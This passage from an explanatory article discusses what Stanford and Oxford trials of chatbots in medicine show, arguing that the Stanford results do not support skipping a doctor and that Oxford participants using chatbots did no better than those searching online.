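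In Stanford's 2025 release on the treatment trial, Jonathan Chen advised patients not to skip the doctor and go straight to a chatbot. The trial doesn't support skipping the doctor, because GPT-4 received cases that doctors had already written up. The Oxford trial shows how much can go wrong when patients have to supply the facts themselves, but it had no group that saw a doctor, so it cannot show how much better a doctor would have done.

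Chen sees a role for AI that talks to patients. He told NPR that its biggest benefit may be "timely and consistent access to medical care". For people who would otherwise wait weeks or see nobody, the useful comparison is between AI and what they would do in the meantime. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot usually searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, and those given chatbots did no better.
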